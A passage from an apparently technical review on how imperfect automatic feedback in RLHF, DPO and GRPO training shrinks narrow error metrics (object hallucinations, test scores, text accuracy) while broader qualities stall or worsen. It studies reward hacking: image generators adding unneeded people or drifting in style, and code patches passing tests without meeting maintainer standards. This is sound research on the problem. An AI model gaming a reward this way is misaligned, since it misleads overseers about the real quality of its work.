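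Such a labeler can easily prefer the worse answer. Suppose it catches 90% of invented objects and 20% of other errors, and never rejects a true claim. One answer includes an invented dog, while another gets the text of a sign wrong, gives the wrong number of people and puts a lamp on the wrong side of the bed. Excluding ties, the labeler prefers the answer with three errors 76% of the time, and training then makes all three errors more likely.

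Detection alone doesn't determine how hard training pushes against an error, because the sampled answers also have to differ. Suppose an answer makes n_i claims of type i, each independently false with probability q_i. The covariance between errors of this type and rejections, which measures how strongly they rise and fall together from one answer to the next, is

$$s_i = (d_i - f_i)\, n_i\, q_i (1 - q_i)$$

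The initial push is therefore strongest against errors that the labeler recognizes and that the model makes often but not always. If the model always makes an error, q_i is 1 and the push is zero, because the labeler never sees an answer without the error to prefer.

The next table applies this formula to invented numbers. Its last column shows what training would finally produce under the RLHF solution described earlier, in which the best model gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β). If the reward r is minus the expected number of rejections, training multiplies the odds that a claim is false by exp(−(d_i − f_i)/β). The example uses β = 0.5.

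| Type of claim | Claims per answer | Share false | Rejected if false / if true | Initial push | Errors per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects | 10 | 10% | 90% / 5% | 0.77 | 1.00 → 0.20 (−80%) |
| Rare objects | 10 | 1% | 90% / 5% | 0.08 | 0.10 → 0.02 (−82%) |
| Positions | 5 | 20% | 60% / 20% | 0.32 | 1.00 → 0.50 (−50%) |
| Actions | 5 | 20% | 25% / 20% | 0.04 | 1.00 → 0.92 (−8%) |
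| Text on a sign | 1 | 100% | 90% / 5% | 0 | 1.00 → 1.00 (0%) |
| All claims | 31 | 13% | | | 4.10 → 2.64 (−36%) |

Object errors fall by about 80% and all errors by 36%, although the scoring rule treats every claim alike. The example shows that differences in detection are enough to produce a gap of that size, but its inputs are made up, so the resemblance to RLAIF-V's 80.7% and 33.7% is not evidence. Errors about rare objects eventually fall as much as those about common ones, but the initial push against them is one-ninth as strong, so a short training run would reduce them less.

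Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived a similar result for GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward. If p is the probability of a wrong answer to a prompt, it changes over time at the rate

$$\dot p = -\eta\, \frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\, p^2 (1-p)^2$$

Here η is the learning rate and σ(p) is the standard deviation of the rewards. J, which equals d − f, is the share of correct answers the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. If J is positive, wrong answers gradually disappear; if it is zero, the model learns nothing; and if it is negative, wrong answers take over. Rad and colleagues deliberately corrupted the rewards while training a small Qwen model to write Python. As predicted, accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

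In this theory, a poor checker slows learning but doesn't change the final result, provided J is above zero. With the detection rates in the table and an error in half of the answers, invented objects would decline about 14 times as fast as wrong actions. Real training runs stop after a limited number of steps, so a difference in speed can look like a difference in what the model can learn. The basic formula also omits the penalty for drifting from the reference model. When the penalty is included, as in the table, poorly detected errors remain more common even at the end.

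Random mistakes by the checker do little harm. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports training runs in which the reward was wrong for a fixed share of both correct and incorrect programs. The best average unit-test score was 0.892 when that share was 5%, 0.869 at 30%, and 0.781 at 50%, where the reward carries no information about correctness. Most of these figures come from one run each. They suggest that a labeler's overall accuracy matters less for the gap than whether its mistakes are concentrated in particular types of error.

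### Changing the feedback in RLAIF-V

Yu and colleagues tested several kinds of feedback on LLaVA 1.5 7B. People judged a sample of the resulting pairs, and the agreement column gives the share in which they found the answer marked as preferred at least as good as the other. Ties count as agreement, so choosing at random would score above 50%.

| Feedback | Human agreement | Object HalBench, responses | AMBER, accuracy |
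|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | | 54.5% | 73.5% |
| 34B labeler, one overall score | 66.7% | 53.1% | 73.5% |
| 34B labeler, claim by claim | 96.7% | 20.6% | 80.5% |
| 12B labeler, claim by claim | 90.0% | 33.0% | 75.2% |
| GPT-4V's preferences | 92.3% | 37.9% | 72.8% |

For the overall score, the labeler was given a long prompt with several criteria and rated each answer as a whole. Training on these ratings brought almost no improvement. When the same labeler was asked about one claim at a time, training on its feedback cut the object error rate by 62%, to 20.6%. The labeler had the same information about the images both times, so the difference came from the form of the question. The 20.6% rate is still about twice the final model's 10.5%, probably because these comparison runs involved less training.

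A labeler's agreement with people doesn't fully predict the result of training. GPT-4V's preferences agreed with people slightly more often than the 12B labeler's did, but they led to a higher object error rate. The agreement figures may also come from small samples, since they are consistent with 30 pairs each for the 34B and 12B labelers and 26 for GPT-4V, so a difference of two points may mean little.

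The error rate also depends on whose answers the labeler compares. When Yu and colleagues trained LLaVA 1.5 7B on the human corrections from RLHF-V, its object error rate was 28.5%. When they instead trained it on its own answers to the same prompts, with LLaVA-NeXT comparing them, the rate was 10.1%. Replacing only the preferred answers with the human-corrected ones raised the rate to 25.7%, even though the corrected answers were more accurate. They suspect that the answers in each pair then differed in superficial ways that were easier to learn than accuracy.

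Yu and colleagues found that the RLHF-V dataset also contains no answers by LLaVA 1.5 7B. Muffin generated 38.7% of the answers, and its scores were negatively correlated with LLaVA 1.5's across the question categories of MMHal-Bench. A labeler may recognize every error in such answers and still provide little useful feedback, because the model in training makes different errors.

The labeler's verdicts on single claims can be combined by counting the rejected claims or by calculating the overall error rate, which is the share of all claims that were rejected. The two methods can rank answers differently. An answer with two rejected claims out of 10 has fewer errors than one with three out of 20, but its error rate is higher (20% versus 15%).

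| Score for an answer | Human agreement | Object HalBench, responses | MHumanEval, any error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of claims rejected | 83.3% | 27.1% (−50%) | 53.4% (−20%) |
| Number of claims rejected | 96.7% | 13.3% (−76%) | 41.8% (−38%) |

The reductions in brackets are relative to the untrained model. Using the count instead of the share nearly doubled the reduction in overall errors, so better feedback helped the broad metric too, but the gap between the two metrics stayed wide. If 96.7% agreement meant that the labeler recognized all types of error almost perfectly, the detection model would predict a smaller gap between types, and the rest of the gap between the metrics would have to come from the arithmetic and the benchmarks. Agreement on pairs can't show whether the labeler recognized all types, because it can often pick the better of two answers by comparing only their object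 errors.

### Feedback from the object metric itself

CHAIR-DPO is an extreme case of feedback that misses some kinds of error, because it labels answers with the object metric itself. Compagnoni and colleagues had a model write two answers to each prompt. An object detector listed which of COCO's 80 object types were in the image, and the preferred answer was the one with the smaller share of mentioned objects missing from that list. For claims about anything other than the presence of these objects, d and f are both zero.

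The two answers tied in nearly 90% of cases. Compagnoni and colleagues dropped these pairs, which left about 70,000 for LLaVA 1.5 7B. In many of the dropped pairs, the answers may have differed in the positions, numbers or colors they described, but the metric gave both the same score. Compagnoni and colleagues also used the metric to decide which saved version of the trained model to keep.

| Test of LLaVA 1.5 7B | Before | After |
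|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench, responses with an object error | 47.4% | 8.6% (−82%) |
| CHAIR on COCO images, responses with an object error | 50.6% | 14.4% (−72%) |
| AMBER, descriptions with an object error | 35.0% | 14.7% (−58%) |
| AMBER, objects covered | 51.7% | 46.6% |
| SEED-Bench, questions about images and video | 61.6% | 60.7% |
| AI2D, questions about diagrams | 56.4% | 54.7% |
| MMMU, college-level questions | 34.2% | 35.2% |

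The object error rates fell by more than half, while scores on general questions changed by less than two points. A second model, LLaVA-MORE 8B, lost between two and three points on MMMU, AI2D and a set of science questions. These general tests measure knowledge and reasoning, not the accuracy of descriptions. The study also has no any-error rate to compare with RLAIF-V's 33.7%.

Feedback restricted to 80 object types reduced Object HalBench errors by 82%, about the same as the 80.7% reduction RLAIF-V achieved with feedback on every claim in an answer. A large improvement on this test is therefore not evidence that the feedback covered other errors, or that training reduced them.

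### Which errors labelers recognize

Published tests suggest that vision models are best at judging whether an object is present. On *FIHA* (2024), a benchmark that separates objects, attributes and relations, most models did this well. GPT-4V's F1 score was below 80 for attributes such as color and size, and below 60 for relations between objects.

Counting and reading text are harder still in crowded images. *VisualOverload* (2025) tested LLaVA-NeXT 7B, a smaller relative of RLAIF-V's labeler, on dense scenes. The model answered 41.6% of attribute questions correctly, where guessing would give 25%. It scored 19.1% on counting and 8.5% on reading text, where guessing would give zero. But a labeler only has to accept or reject a number or word it is given, which is easier than producing one, so these scores suggest an order of difficulty but don't give values for d and f.

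RefoMB, the broad test that Yu and colleagues built for RLAIF-V, shows more directly where training helped. The table combines RefoMB's development and test tasks and shows how much each model's trustworthiness win rate against GPT-4V changed. It omits two kinds of reasoning that have 15 tasks or fewer.

| Kind of task | Tasks | 7B model, change in points | 12B model, change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
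| Fine-grained perception | 85 | +11 | +14 |
| Coarse perception (scene, style) | 69 | +14 | +1 |
| Creative writing about an image | 45 | +17 | +10 |
| Reading text and formulas | 39 | +6 | 0 |
| Reasoning about relations | 52 | +4 | +22 |
| Reasoning about attributes | 44 | −2 | +7 |

Both models improved little at reading text. This fits the detection model, because text was also the weakest of these six areas for both labelers when they answered RefoMB's development tasks themselves. The results for relations fit less well. The 7B model gained four points and the 12B model gained 22, though nothing suggests that the 12B model judged relations much better than the 34B labeler did. With so few tasks of each kind, differences of ten points could be due to chance.

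Better measurements are scarce, partly because object errors are also the easiest to study. *GLSim* (2025), a method for detecting hallucinations, focuses on objects because comprehensive benchmarks of attribute and relation errors in free-form descriptions are lacking. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also covers only objects, in part because they have the clearest correct labels.

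### Feedback on each type of error

If blind spots in the feedback cause the gap, feedback that covers more types of error should reduce more of them. *FGAIF* (Jing and Du, 2024) tested this by using separate rewards for objects, attributes and relations.

1. ChatGPT split each answer into short segments and extracted the claims of each type.
2. LLaVA 1.5 checked every claim against the image. A segment counted as faulty for a type if it contained at least one false claim of that type.
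3. Three reward models, one per type, learned to predict these labels.
4. Reinforcement learning then penalized the model at the end of each faulty segment, with a weighted sum of the three predictions.

Jing and Du repeated the training without each reward in turn, and also with a single reward for the whole answer.

| Rewards used | MMHal-Bench, any error | CHAIR, responses with an object error |
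|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 7.0% |
| One reward for the whole answer | 60% | 7.0% |
| Attributes and relations | 56% | 6.8% |
| Objects and relations | 45% | 6.3% |
| Objects and attributes | 44% | 6.4% |
| All three | 36% | 6.2% |

Without the object reward, the object error rate barely fell, as the detection model predicts. Adding any one of the three rewards to the other two also lowered the any-error rate further. The single reward had little effect, much like the single overall score in RLAIF-V.

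The usual pattern is reversed here. With all three rewards, the any-error rate fell by 46% and the object error rate by only 11%, so alignment training doesn't always improve the narrow metric more. But this is weak evidence about the size of the gap, because MMHal-Bench is small, its judge doesn't see the images, and object errors were already rare before the reinforcement learning.

Human correction offers a cleaner test, because people can recognize all of these errors. In RLHF-V, annotators made an average of 2.65 corrections per answer, in about 64 words of text. Yu and colleagues gave the corrected passages extra weight by changing how DPO calculates the log probability of an answer y:

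$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{\text{unchanged}} \log p(y_t) + \gamma \sum_{\text{corrected}} \log p(y_t)\Big]$$

Here p(y_t) is the probability of each token given the prompt and the preceding tokens, γ is 5, and N is the number of unchanged tokens plus γ times the number of corrected ones. If eight of an answer's 80 tokens are in corrected passages, their share of the total weight rises from 10% to 36%.

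To isolate the effect of the corrections, the next table starts from the model after only supervised training on VQAv2. People marked all the errors.

| Errors | Supervised training only | With corrections, plain DPO | With corrections, extra weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 34.3% | 21.9% (−36%) | 21.9% (−36%) |
| Positions | 17.1% | 11.6% (−32%) | 7.5% (−56%) |
| Numbers | 17.1% | 11.6% (−32%) | 14.4% (−16%) |
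| Any error | 65.1% | 57.5% (−12%) | 55.5% (−15%) |

With plain DPO, all three types of error fell by about a third, as the detection model predicts for a labeler that recognizes them about equally well. The any-error rate fell less, by 12%, as the arithmetic described earlier would predict. The extra weight seems to have helped with positions and hurt with numbers, but both differences come from a handful of answers.

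Precise feedback also needed less data in the same study, where 200 corrected answers reduced hallucination about as much as 2,200 human comparisons of whole answers. More recent methods also use more precise feedback. *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* describes a reward model that checks image-related claims one by one during reinforcement learning. *ClaimDiff-RL* counts false claims and missing facts separately, because a single overall reward can reduce hallucination by making the model leave facts out.

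Two other studies suggest that more detailed feedback isn't always enough to make broad error metrics improve as fast as narrow ones. In one of them, *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2025) assembled about 21,000 training examples, each with two images and two texts that differ in a small but important detail. LLaVA 1.5 7B's object error rate fell by 63%, from 54.7% to 20.3%, but its MMHal-Bench error rate fell by only 25%, from 59% to 44%.

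*Stop learning it all to mitigate visual hallucination* (Yoon, Song and Park, 2025) restricted the loss to the wrong words, such as the "11:20" in a misread clock time. The share of LLaVA 1.5's responses with an object error fell from 66.8% to 20.1%, but its POPE score rose only from 85.9 to 87.0. For Qwen-VL-Chat, the object error rate fell by about a third, the MMHal-Bench score stayed the same and the POPE score fell by almost two points.

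How training uses the feedback also matters. When Li and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.6 7B to compare only the texts, its error rate on MMHal-Bench rose from 43% to 53%. When they added loss terms that also compared the images, the rate was 32%. Both versions used the same training data, so a labeler's blind spots can't explain the difference. A model that compares only texts may learn which wording tends to win without making better use of the image.

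### Models that surpass their labeler

The trained RLAIF-V 7B model made fewer errors than its 34B labeler, both on objects and overall, but it was not better in general. Its accuracy on AMBER's yes-or-no questions was 76.8%, compared with the labeler's 81.4%. On MMStar, a test of general visual ability, it scored 35.4% and the labeler scored 51.6%.

This result is compatible with the idea that a labeler's weaknesses limit training, because d and f describe how well the labeler answers a question about one claim, and it can do that much better than it writes a description. While writing, a model may add a sofa because living rooms usually have one. A separate question about the sofa gives it another chance to check the image. Jing and Du also relied on short questions for this reason. Training combines thousands of such checks, so many of the labeler's random mistakes cancel out.

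The 12B model improved in the same way when trained on its own labels. It could learn to avoid mistakes that it recognized when questioned, but not those that it made again when questioned. If it misreads a clock as 11:20 both when writing and when questioned, it accepts the wrong time and rejects any sampled answer that gives the right one. Then d is smaller than f, and training makes the misreading more common.

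Yu and colleagues measured human agreement with whole pairs, which doesn't show how often this happens. To find out, people would have to check a sample of the labeler's verdicts separately for objects, positions, numbers and text. Researchers could then multiply each type's d − f by how much its errors vary between answers to predict which errors should fall most, and compare that prediction with the errors that people mark after training.

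## When the rewarded measure improves and other qualities worsen

Training changes the whole model, so it can raise the rewarded score while making errors that the feedback can't detect more common. Suppose object errors fall from 50% of responses to 10%, while all other errors stay at 30% and occur independently of object errors. The share of responses with at least one error then falls from 65% to 37%. If the same training pushes the other errors up to 40%, that share falls only to 46%.

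Researchers call the more serious cases reward hacking. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) defines it as optimizing an imperfect substitute for the true goal in a way that lowers performance on the goal itself. A model that only fails to improve in other respects doesn't meet this definition, although a gap also opens between its narrow and broad metrics.

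### A bonus for one task out of two

The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) model this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* and illustrate it with a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

In the model, a teacher puts effort t₁ into basic skills and t₂ into higher-order thinking, at a personal cost C(t₁, t₂). The school values these efforts at B(t₁, t₂) but can measure only the first, with a random error of variance σ². It pays a fixed wage plus a bonus of α per unit of measured performance. The best bonus is

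$$\alpha = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma^2\,(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22})}$$

The subscripts of B and C stand for derivatives. B₁ is the value of an additional unit of effort on basic skills, and C₁₂ measures how much effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other. The denominator allows for the teacher's dislike of risky pay, r, and equals 1 if the test is perfectly accurate. Each additional unit of effort on basic skills changes the effort on thinking skills by −C₁₂/C₂₂, so the numerator is the value of the measured gain minus the value of the effort on thinking skills it displaces.

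Suppose the test is perfectly accurate and each unit of effort on basic skills displaces half a unit of effort on thinking skills. If both are worth 1 per unit, the best bonus is 0.5. If thinking skills are worth 3 per unit instead, the best bonus is −0.5, so the school shouldn't reward test results.

A neural network doesn't get tired, but a penalty for drifting from the reference model gives it a limited budget for change. For small changes, this penalty grows roughly with the square of the change. Let t₁ and t₂ now stand for the changes in a measured and an unmeasured quality. Training then maximizes

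$$\alpha t_1 - \frac{\beta}{2}\left(c_{11}t_1^2 + 2c_{12}t_1t_2 + c_{22}t_2^2\right), \qquad \text{which gives } t_2 = -\frac{c_{12}}{c_{22}}\,t_1$$

If c₁₂ is positive, improving the measured quality with the smallest penalty makes the other quality worse. If c₁₂ is zero, the other quality doesn't change. In this simple version, β doesn't affect the ratio between the two changes, so a stronger penalty reduces the damage and the gain in the same proportion.

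The result reverses when the two tasks help each other. If C₁₂ is negative, teaching basic skills makes thinking skills easier to teach, and the best bonus is larger than for unrelated tasks. Similarly, a speech model that learns to pronounce a difficult name may also say it more fluently.

The conflict also matters less if the buyer can check the second quality in another way. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why incentives for finishing on time are rare in home remodeling contracts but common in commercial construction. Commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality better, so the builder can't easily save time by doing worse work.

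### Accurate but monotonous speech

The Korean speech experiment by Shin and colleagues is an example of competing qualities. They trained Llasa-1B, an open speech model, on about 36,000 hours of Korean and then on 18 hours of one woman's conversations with customers. Next, they applied GRPO with 1.6 million text prompts. The reward was a weighted harmonic mean of transcription accuracy (weight 0.6) and the speech's likelihood under the model (0.4), so a low value for either sharply lowered the reward. Neither part measured pitch or phrasing directly.

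They measured the character error rate on 50 utterances from real call-center conversations. Also, 27 people aged 20 to 60 listened to pairs of anonymous samples and chose the one with more natural pitch and flow. Their 596 votes were used to calculate Elo ratings, which are based on head-to-head results, as in chess.

| Model | Character error rate | Listener rating |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2.90% | 1,150 |
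| GRPO, accuracy and likelihood | 2.20% | 754 |
| GRPO, with speaker similarity added | 42.63% | 879 |
| DPO on human preferences, round 1 | 5.80% | 1,097 |
| DPO on human preferences, round 2 | 3.60% | 1,190 |
| DPO on human preferences, round 3 | 3.30% | 1,064 |

GRPO reduced character errors by 24% but flattened the pitch, and the listener rating fell by 396 points. On the usual Elo scale, a gap that size means listeners would prefer the original model in about 91% of comparisons. The GRPO model had the lowest error rate of all the systems tested but also the lowest listener rating, below three commercial services. The likelihood term may have contributed to the flat pitch, since it favors the most typical way of saying a sentence, but Shin and colleagues report no run without it.

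They then added a third reward term, for resemblance to the original speaker's voice. The resemblance increased, but the model often failed to end its utterances, and the character error rate, which the reward already covered, rose to 42.63%. Listeners still rated this version above the first GRPO model, perhaps because they were asked about pitch and flow rather than accuracy. The new term didn't restore the quality that the reward left unmeasured.

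For DPO, people compared 200 new pairs of samples in each of three rounds. Training began from the original model, so the results show that training on human preferences avoided the monotonous pitch, but they don't show whether it could repair it. They are also weak evidence of improvement over the original. The second-round model rated 40 points higher, which corresponds to winning about 56% of comparisons. Each system took part in only about 130 comparisons, so the difference could be due to chance. The first- and third-round models rated below the original, and all three made more character errors than it did.

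### Extending the reward to a missed error

Sometimes researchers can measure the neglected quality. Many Japanese characters have several readings, and the context determines the right one. The character for "person", for example, is read *hito* on its own but *jin* in the word for "foreigner". If a speech model produces the wrong reading, a recognizer that writes ordinary Japanese may still identify the intended word and write the correct character. In that case, the ordinary character error rate does not count the mistake.

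In *Pronunciation-Oriented Reinforcement Learning for Japanese Text-to-Speech with Kana-Domain ASR Rewards*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a speech recognizer that writes kana, the Japanese script that spells out sounds. The reward compared the recognizer's transcript with the correct pronunciation. They trained one model with this reward and another with the ordinary one, keeping the rest of the method the same. Each test sentence contains a character whose reading depends on the context.

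| Model | Ordinary character error rate | Errors in the target readings | Same readings, independent recognizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 6.08% | 10.77% | 16.69% |
| Ordinary reward | 4.10% (−33%) | 9.65% (−10%) | 14.78% (−11%) |
| Pronunciation reward | 4.15% (−32%) | 7.17% (−33%) | 11.52% (−31%) |

With the ordinary reward, the measured error rate fell by a third, but errors in the readings fell by only a tenth. With the pronunciation reward, both fell by about a third. The model could clearly learn the readings, so the gap under the ordinary reward came mainly from what that reward measured. The independent recognizer played no part in training, so the improvement isn't just an adaptation to one recognizer. Because the readings improved somewhat even under the ordinary reward, it appears that training neglected the readings rather than that the model hacked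 the reward.

When models were trained on the new reward without a penalty for drifting from the original model, their average output more than doubled in length within a few thousand training steps. The models in the table were trained with the penalty, and their speech stayed about as long as before. Their automatic scores for voice similarity and sound quality also changed little, but Zhu and colleagues did not have people listen to the results, so they could have missed a loss of natural intonation like the one in the Korean study.

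Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at ByteDance made a similar change for Chinese in *SwanVoice*. They reward correct sounds and tones instead of correct characters, along with similarity to the speaker's voice. They note that neither reward covers expressiveness.

A study of Cantonese speech for older listeners found that speaking style is harder to turn into a reward. Han, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Elder-Facing Speech Synthesis*, asked healthcare professionals to record 125 texts twice, once as they would speak to an older person and once in the style of a news broadcast. A reward model learned to recognize the first style, and GRPO trained the speech model on that score combined with a reward for correct pronunciation. The professionals spoke slowly and paused often, and the speech model exaggerated this. Silence grew from 5.4 seconds per sample, the same as the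 professionals' average, to 11.5. The average rating from eight listeners aged 66 to 83 fell from 3.55 to 2.70 out of 5. Syllable errors also rose from 9.9% to 11.6%, even though correct pronunciation was rewarded.

This happened despite a drift penalty. The team then retrained the reward model several times on the speech model's latest output, with most of these samples labeled as worse than the experts' speech. Exaggerated pauses no longer earned a high reward, and silences returned to 5.4 seconds. Syllable errors fell to 7.5% and the rating rose to 3.78. That rating is far higher than with the fixed reward model but, with so few listeners, not clearly higher than the 3.55 before reinforcement learning.

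### Image generators under automatic rewards

Research on image generation offers more evidence because several groups have used the same base model and similar rewards. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adapted GRPO to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. In one experiment, the reward was based on GenEval's object detector and color check. An image with three giraffes received 0.75 when the prompt specified four. In another experiment, the model generated images of signs with specified text, and the reward depended on how many characters would have to change to correct the text in the image.

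To check whether other qualities had worsened, they scored images generated from DrawBench, a separate set of varied prompts. The first two scores in the table estimate visual appeal and technical quality, and the other three come from models that predict human preferences. Higher scores are better.

| Training | Rewarded score | Aesthetic Score | DeQA | ImageReward | PickScore | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
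| None | 0.63 (GenEval), 0.59 (text) | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 | 22.34 | 3.33 |
| GenEval, no drift penalty | 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 21.16 | 2.94 |
| GenEval, with penalty | 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 22.37 | 3.51 |
| Text, no drift penalty | 0.93 | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 21.79 | 3.15 |
| Text, with penalty | 0.92 | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 22.44 | 3.42 |

Without the penalty, all five unrewarded scores fell in both experiments. With it, the three preference scores rose or held steady, technical quality hardly changed, and visual appeal fell slightly. The two GenEval models have the same rewarded score, so nobody could tell from GenEval alone that one produces much worse images.

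This result also shows a limit of the simple budget model, in which a stronger penalty reduces the gain and the damage in the same proportion. Here the penalty removed most of the damage without lowering the final GenEval score, though training took longer. A likely reason is that many different images can earn the maximum reward. For example, a sharp photograph and a smeared one can both show four giraffes, and the penalty favors whichever is closer to what the original model would have produced.

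When Liu and colleagues rewarded PickScore itself without a penalty, the quality scores still rose, but the model began to produce nearly identical images from different random starting points. With the penalty, the images remained varied. Scores that rate one image at a time don't measure this variety, so they can't show when it is lost.

Later methods have raised the rewarded scores slightly. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares Flow-GRPO's successors on GenEval, text accuracy and PickScore, the three measures that Liu and colleagues rewarded, and reports a top GenEval score of 0.97. The comparison does not show whether the images also improved in other ways.

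### Human judgments of the trained generators

*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) tested whether the improvement on GenEval was real, using the public Flow-GRPO model and 398 new prompts. An image counted as correct only if two automatic judges, neither of them the original reward, accepted it. The share of correct images rose from 41.2% to 68.0%. On 140 prompts with GenEval's types of task but objects unfamiliar to its detector, failures fell by 78%, close to the 86% reduction implied by the published GenEval scores. On 258 prompts with harder combinations of familiar objects, failures fell by 38%.

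People confirmed a large gain on prompts that specify a position, such as one object to the left of another. A single image from the trained model was correct for 92% of these prompts, while eight images from the original model included a correct one for only 52%. For all other prompts, choosing from three of the original model's images worked as well as taking one from the trained model.

The trained model's measured advantage depended on whether people or a detector judged the images. In one comparison, the original model generated 16 images for each prompt and a separate model selected the best. People found the trained model's single image correct 5.5 percentage points more often than the selected one. The difference was 10.8 points when measured with a detector similar to the reward. That detector accepted 89.7% of the trained model's correct images but only 78.9% of the correct images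 selected from the original model's output. Training against a detector can therefore inflate scores from similar detectors, even when much of the improvement is real. This bias is separate from GenEval's growing tendency to reject correct images from newer generators.

Bhatnagar also found that the trained model's images were less varied, even though training included a small drift penalty. By one measure, 32 images for the same prompt amounted to 3.1 clearly different ones, compared with 4.3 for the original model.

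The human checks in that study covered only whether an image matched its prompt. Two other studies also asked people about visual quality, and both found that it fell after training. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, trained Stable Diffusion 3 with Flow-GRPO and raised its text accuracy from 0.58 to 0.91. Twelve expert evaluators compared the trained model with the original, and the trained model did worse on aesthetics and image quality. *GDRO* (2026) reports a vote on images from another generator, FLUX.1. The original model received 33.1% of the votes for quality, and a Flow-GRPO version with a text accuracy of 0.87 received 17.9%. The trained version also received fewer votes for matching the prompt, 16.9% against 26.7%, even though the reward was meant to improve text accuracy, which is part of matching the prompt.

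The damage grows with further training. *GDRO* used UnifiedReward to give each model three scores. At a text accuracy of 0.87, one score was higher than the original model's and two were lower. At 0.95, all three were lower. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) describes a similar sequence with a learned reward, in which the rewarded and unrewarded scores rose together at first, but the unrewarded score later stalled or fell. The generator had begun to add unneeded people to scenes and drift toward an anime style, both of which raised its reward.

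### Why unrewarded qualities decline

The labeler model from the previous section explains why training doesn't remove an error that the reward can't detect, but not why such errors become more common. Han, Liao and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for image generators in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*. In the ideal solution of RLHF, the reward only rescales the original model's probabilities, so an image that this model would never produce can't appear, however high its reward. Practical training instead adjusts the steps by which the generator turns noise into an image, which can lead to images that the original model would never produce. A reward for legible text depends only on the letters, so it doesn't fall when the rest of the image gets worse.

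Hong and colleagues found that common rewards detect such damage poorly. They collected 202 pairs of images in which one had visible defects, such as a distorted tennis racket or a duplicated limb, and the other had none. An object detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs. HPS, a model that predicts human preferences, scored the clean image higher in 108 pairs and the defective one higher in 94, which is little better than chance.

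They also trained Janus-Pro-1B, a small image generator, with each reward in turn. The detector reward raised the detector's score but lowered scores for aesthetics and human preference. The HPS reward had roughly the opposite effect, raising aesthetic scores but making compositions less accurate. Combining the two rewards gave more moderate gains in both, but the defects remained.

However, the same paper reports that on WISE, a separate benchmark, the model trained with the detector reward scored higher than the original on consistency with the prompt, realism (0.41, up from 0.36) and aesthetics. Whether an unrewarded quality appears to decline can thus depend on the test, and the studies with human judges are better evidence than any single automatic score.

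### What the remedies achieved

The drift penalty is the simplest remedy, but its results vary. Liu and colleagues reached almost the same text accuracy with the penalty as without it. Mao and colleagues reached only 0.80 with it, compared with 0.91 for their main Flow-GRPO model, and found the images worse than those from their own method. Their runs may have been too short, since the penalty slows training. They also point out that a strong penalty prevents learning, while a weak one allows reward hacking. *GARDO* (2025) applies the penalty to only some samples and reports a GenEval score of 0.95 with an Aesthetic Score of 5.23, about the same as Flow-GRPO with an ordinary penalty.

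Mao and colleagues instead combined the text reward with a score for similarity to good reference images for the same prompt, since a plain, ugly sign can earn full marks on text alone. Text accuracy stayed at 0.91, and evaluators preferred the new model's aesthetics to Flow-GRPO's in 85.3% of comparisons. Against the original Stable Diffusion 3, evaluators preferred the new model in 77.6% of comparisons on matching the prompt but still slightly favored the original on aesthetics. The reference images came from Qwen-Image, a stronger generator, so part of the improvement may come from imitating a better model.

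Han, Liao and their coauthors also use good examples, but in the loss function instead of the reward. Ordinary preference training for image generators can lower its loss by making the dispreferred image less likely without making the preferred one much more likely. Their version adds a term that keeps the model close to the preferred image. It raised the text accuracy of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium by 47.5% and the average of four metrics by 16.0%.

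A third approach is to measure the neglected quality directly. Hong and colleagues used about 200 example images to refine a written instruction that asks a vision model whether an image contains unrealistic defects. With this instruction, the model scored the clean image higher in 161 of the 202 pairs. Adding its score to the detector reward raised realism on WISE from 0.41 to 0.56, and aesthetics and consistency with the prompt also improved. Adding it to HPS raised realism from 0.45 to 0.58, but the aesthetic score fell from 0.61 to 0.55.

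## Passing automatic checks and meeting expert standards in code and mathematics

A program can check whether code passes a set of tests, or whether the solution to a math problem ends with the right number. An expert who reviews the code or reads the whole solution applies a broader standard. Developers have used both automatic checks as rewards, so a gap between narrow and broad metrics could well appear in these fields too. However, most of the evidence compares successive models rather than one model before and after alignment training. Newer models also differ in size, pretraining data and other ways, so these comparisons are only indirect evidence about alignment training.

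### Patches that pass the tests

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, consists of 500 real bug fixes from twelve popular Python projects, according to the research group Epoch AI. For each bug, a model writes a patch (a set of code changes), and the benchmark runs tests that came with the original fix. In a real project, the patch would also have to satisfy a maintainer, who decides what to merge into the code.

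In *Research Update* (2025), the nonprofit evaluator METR examined AI agents' work on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agents often wrote code that worked but wasn't ready to use, because it lacked tests, broke formatting rules or was poorly written.

METR followed this with a larger study in March 2026. Four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written patches without being told who had written them. The patches came from five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (mid-2024) to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (both 2025). In its main analysis, METR counted patches that failed the tests as rejected.

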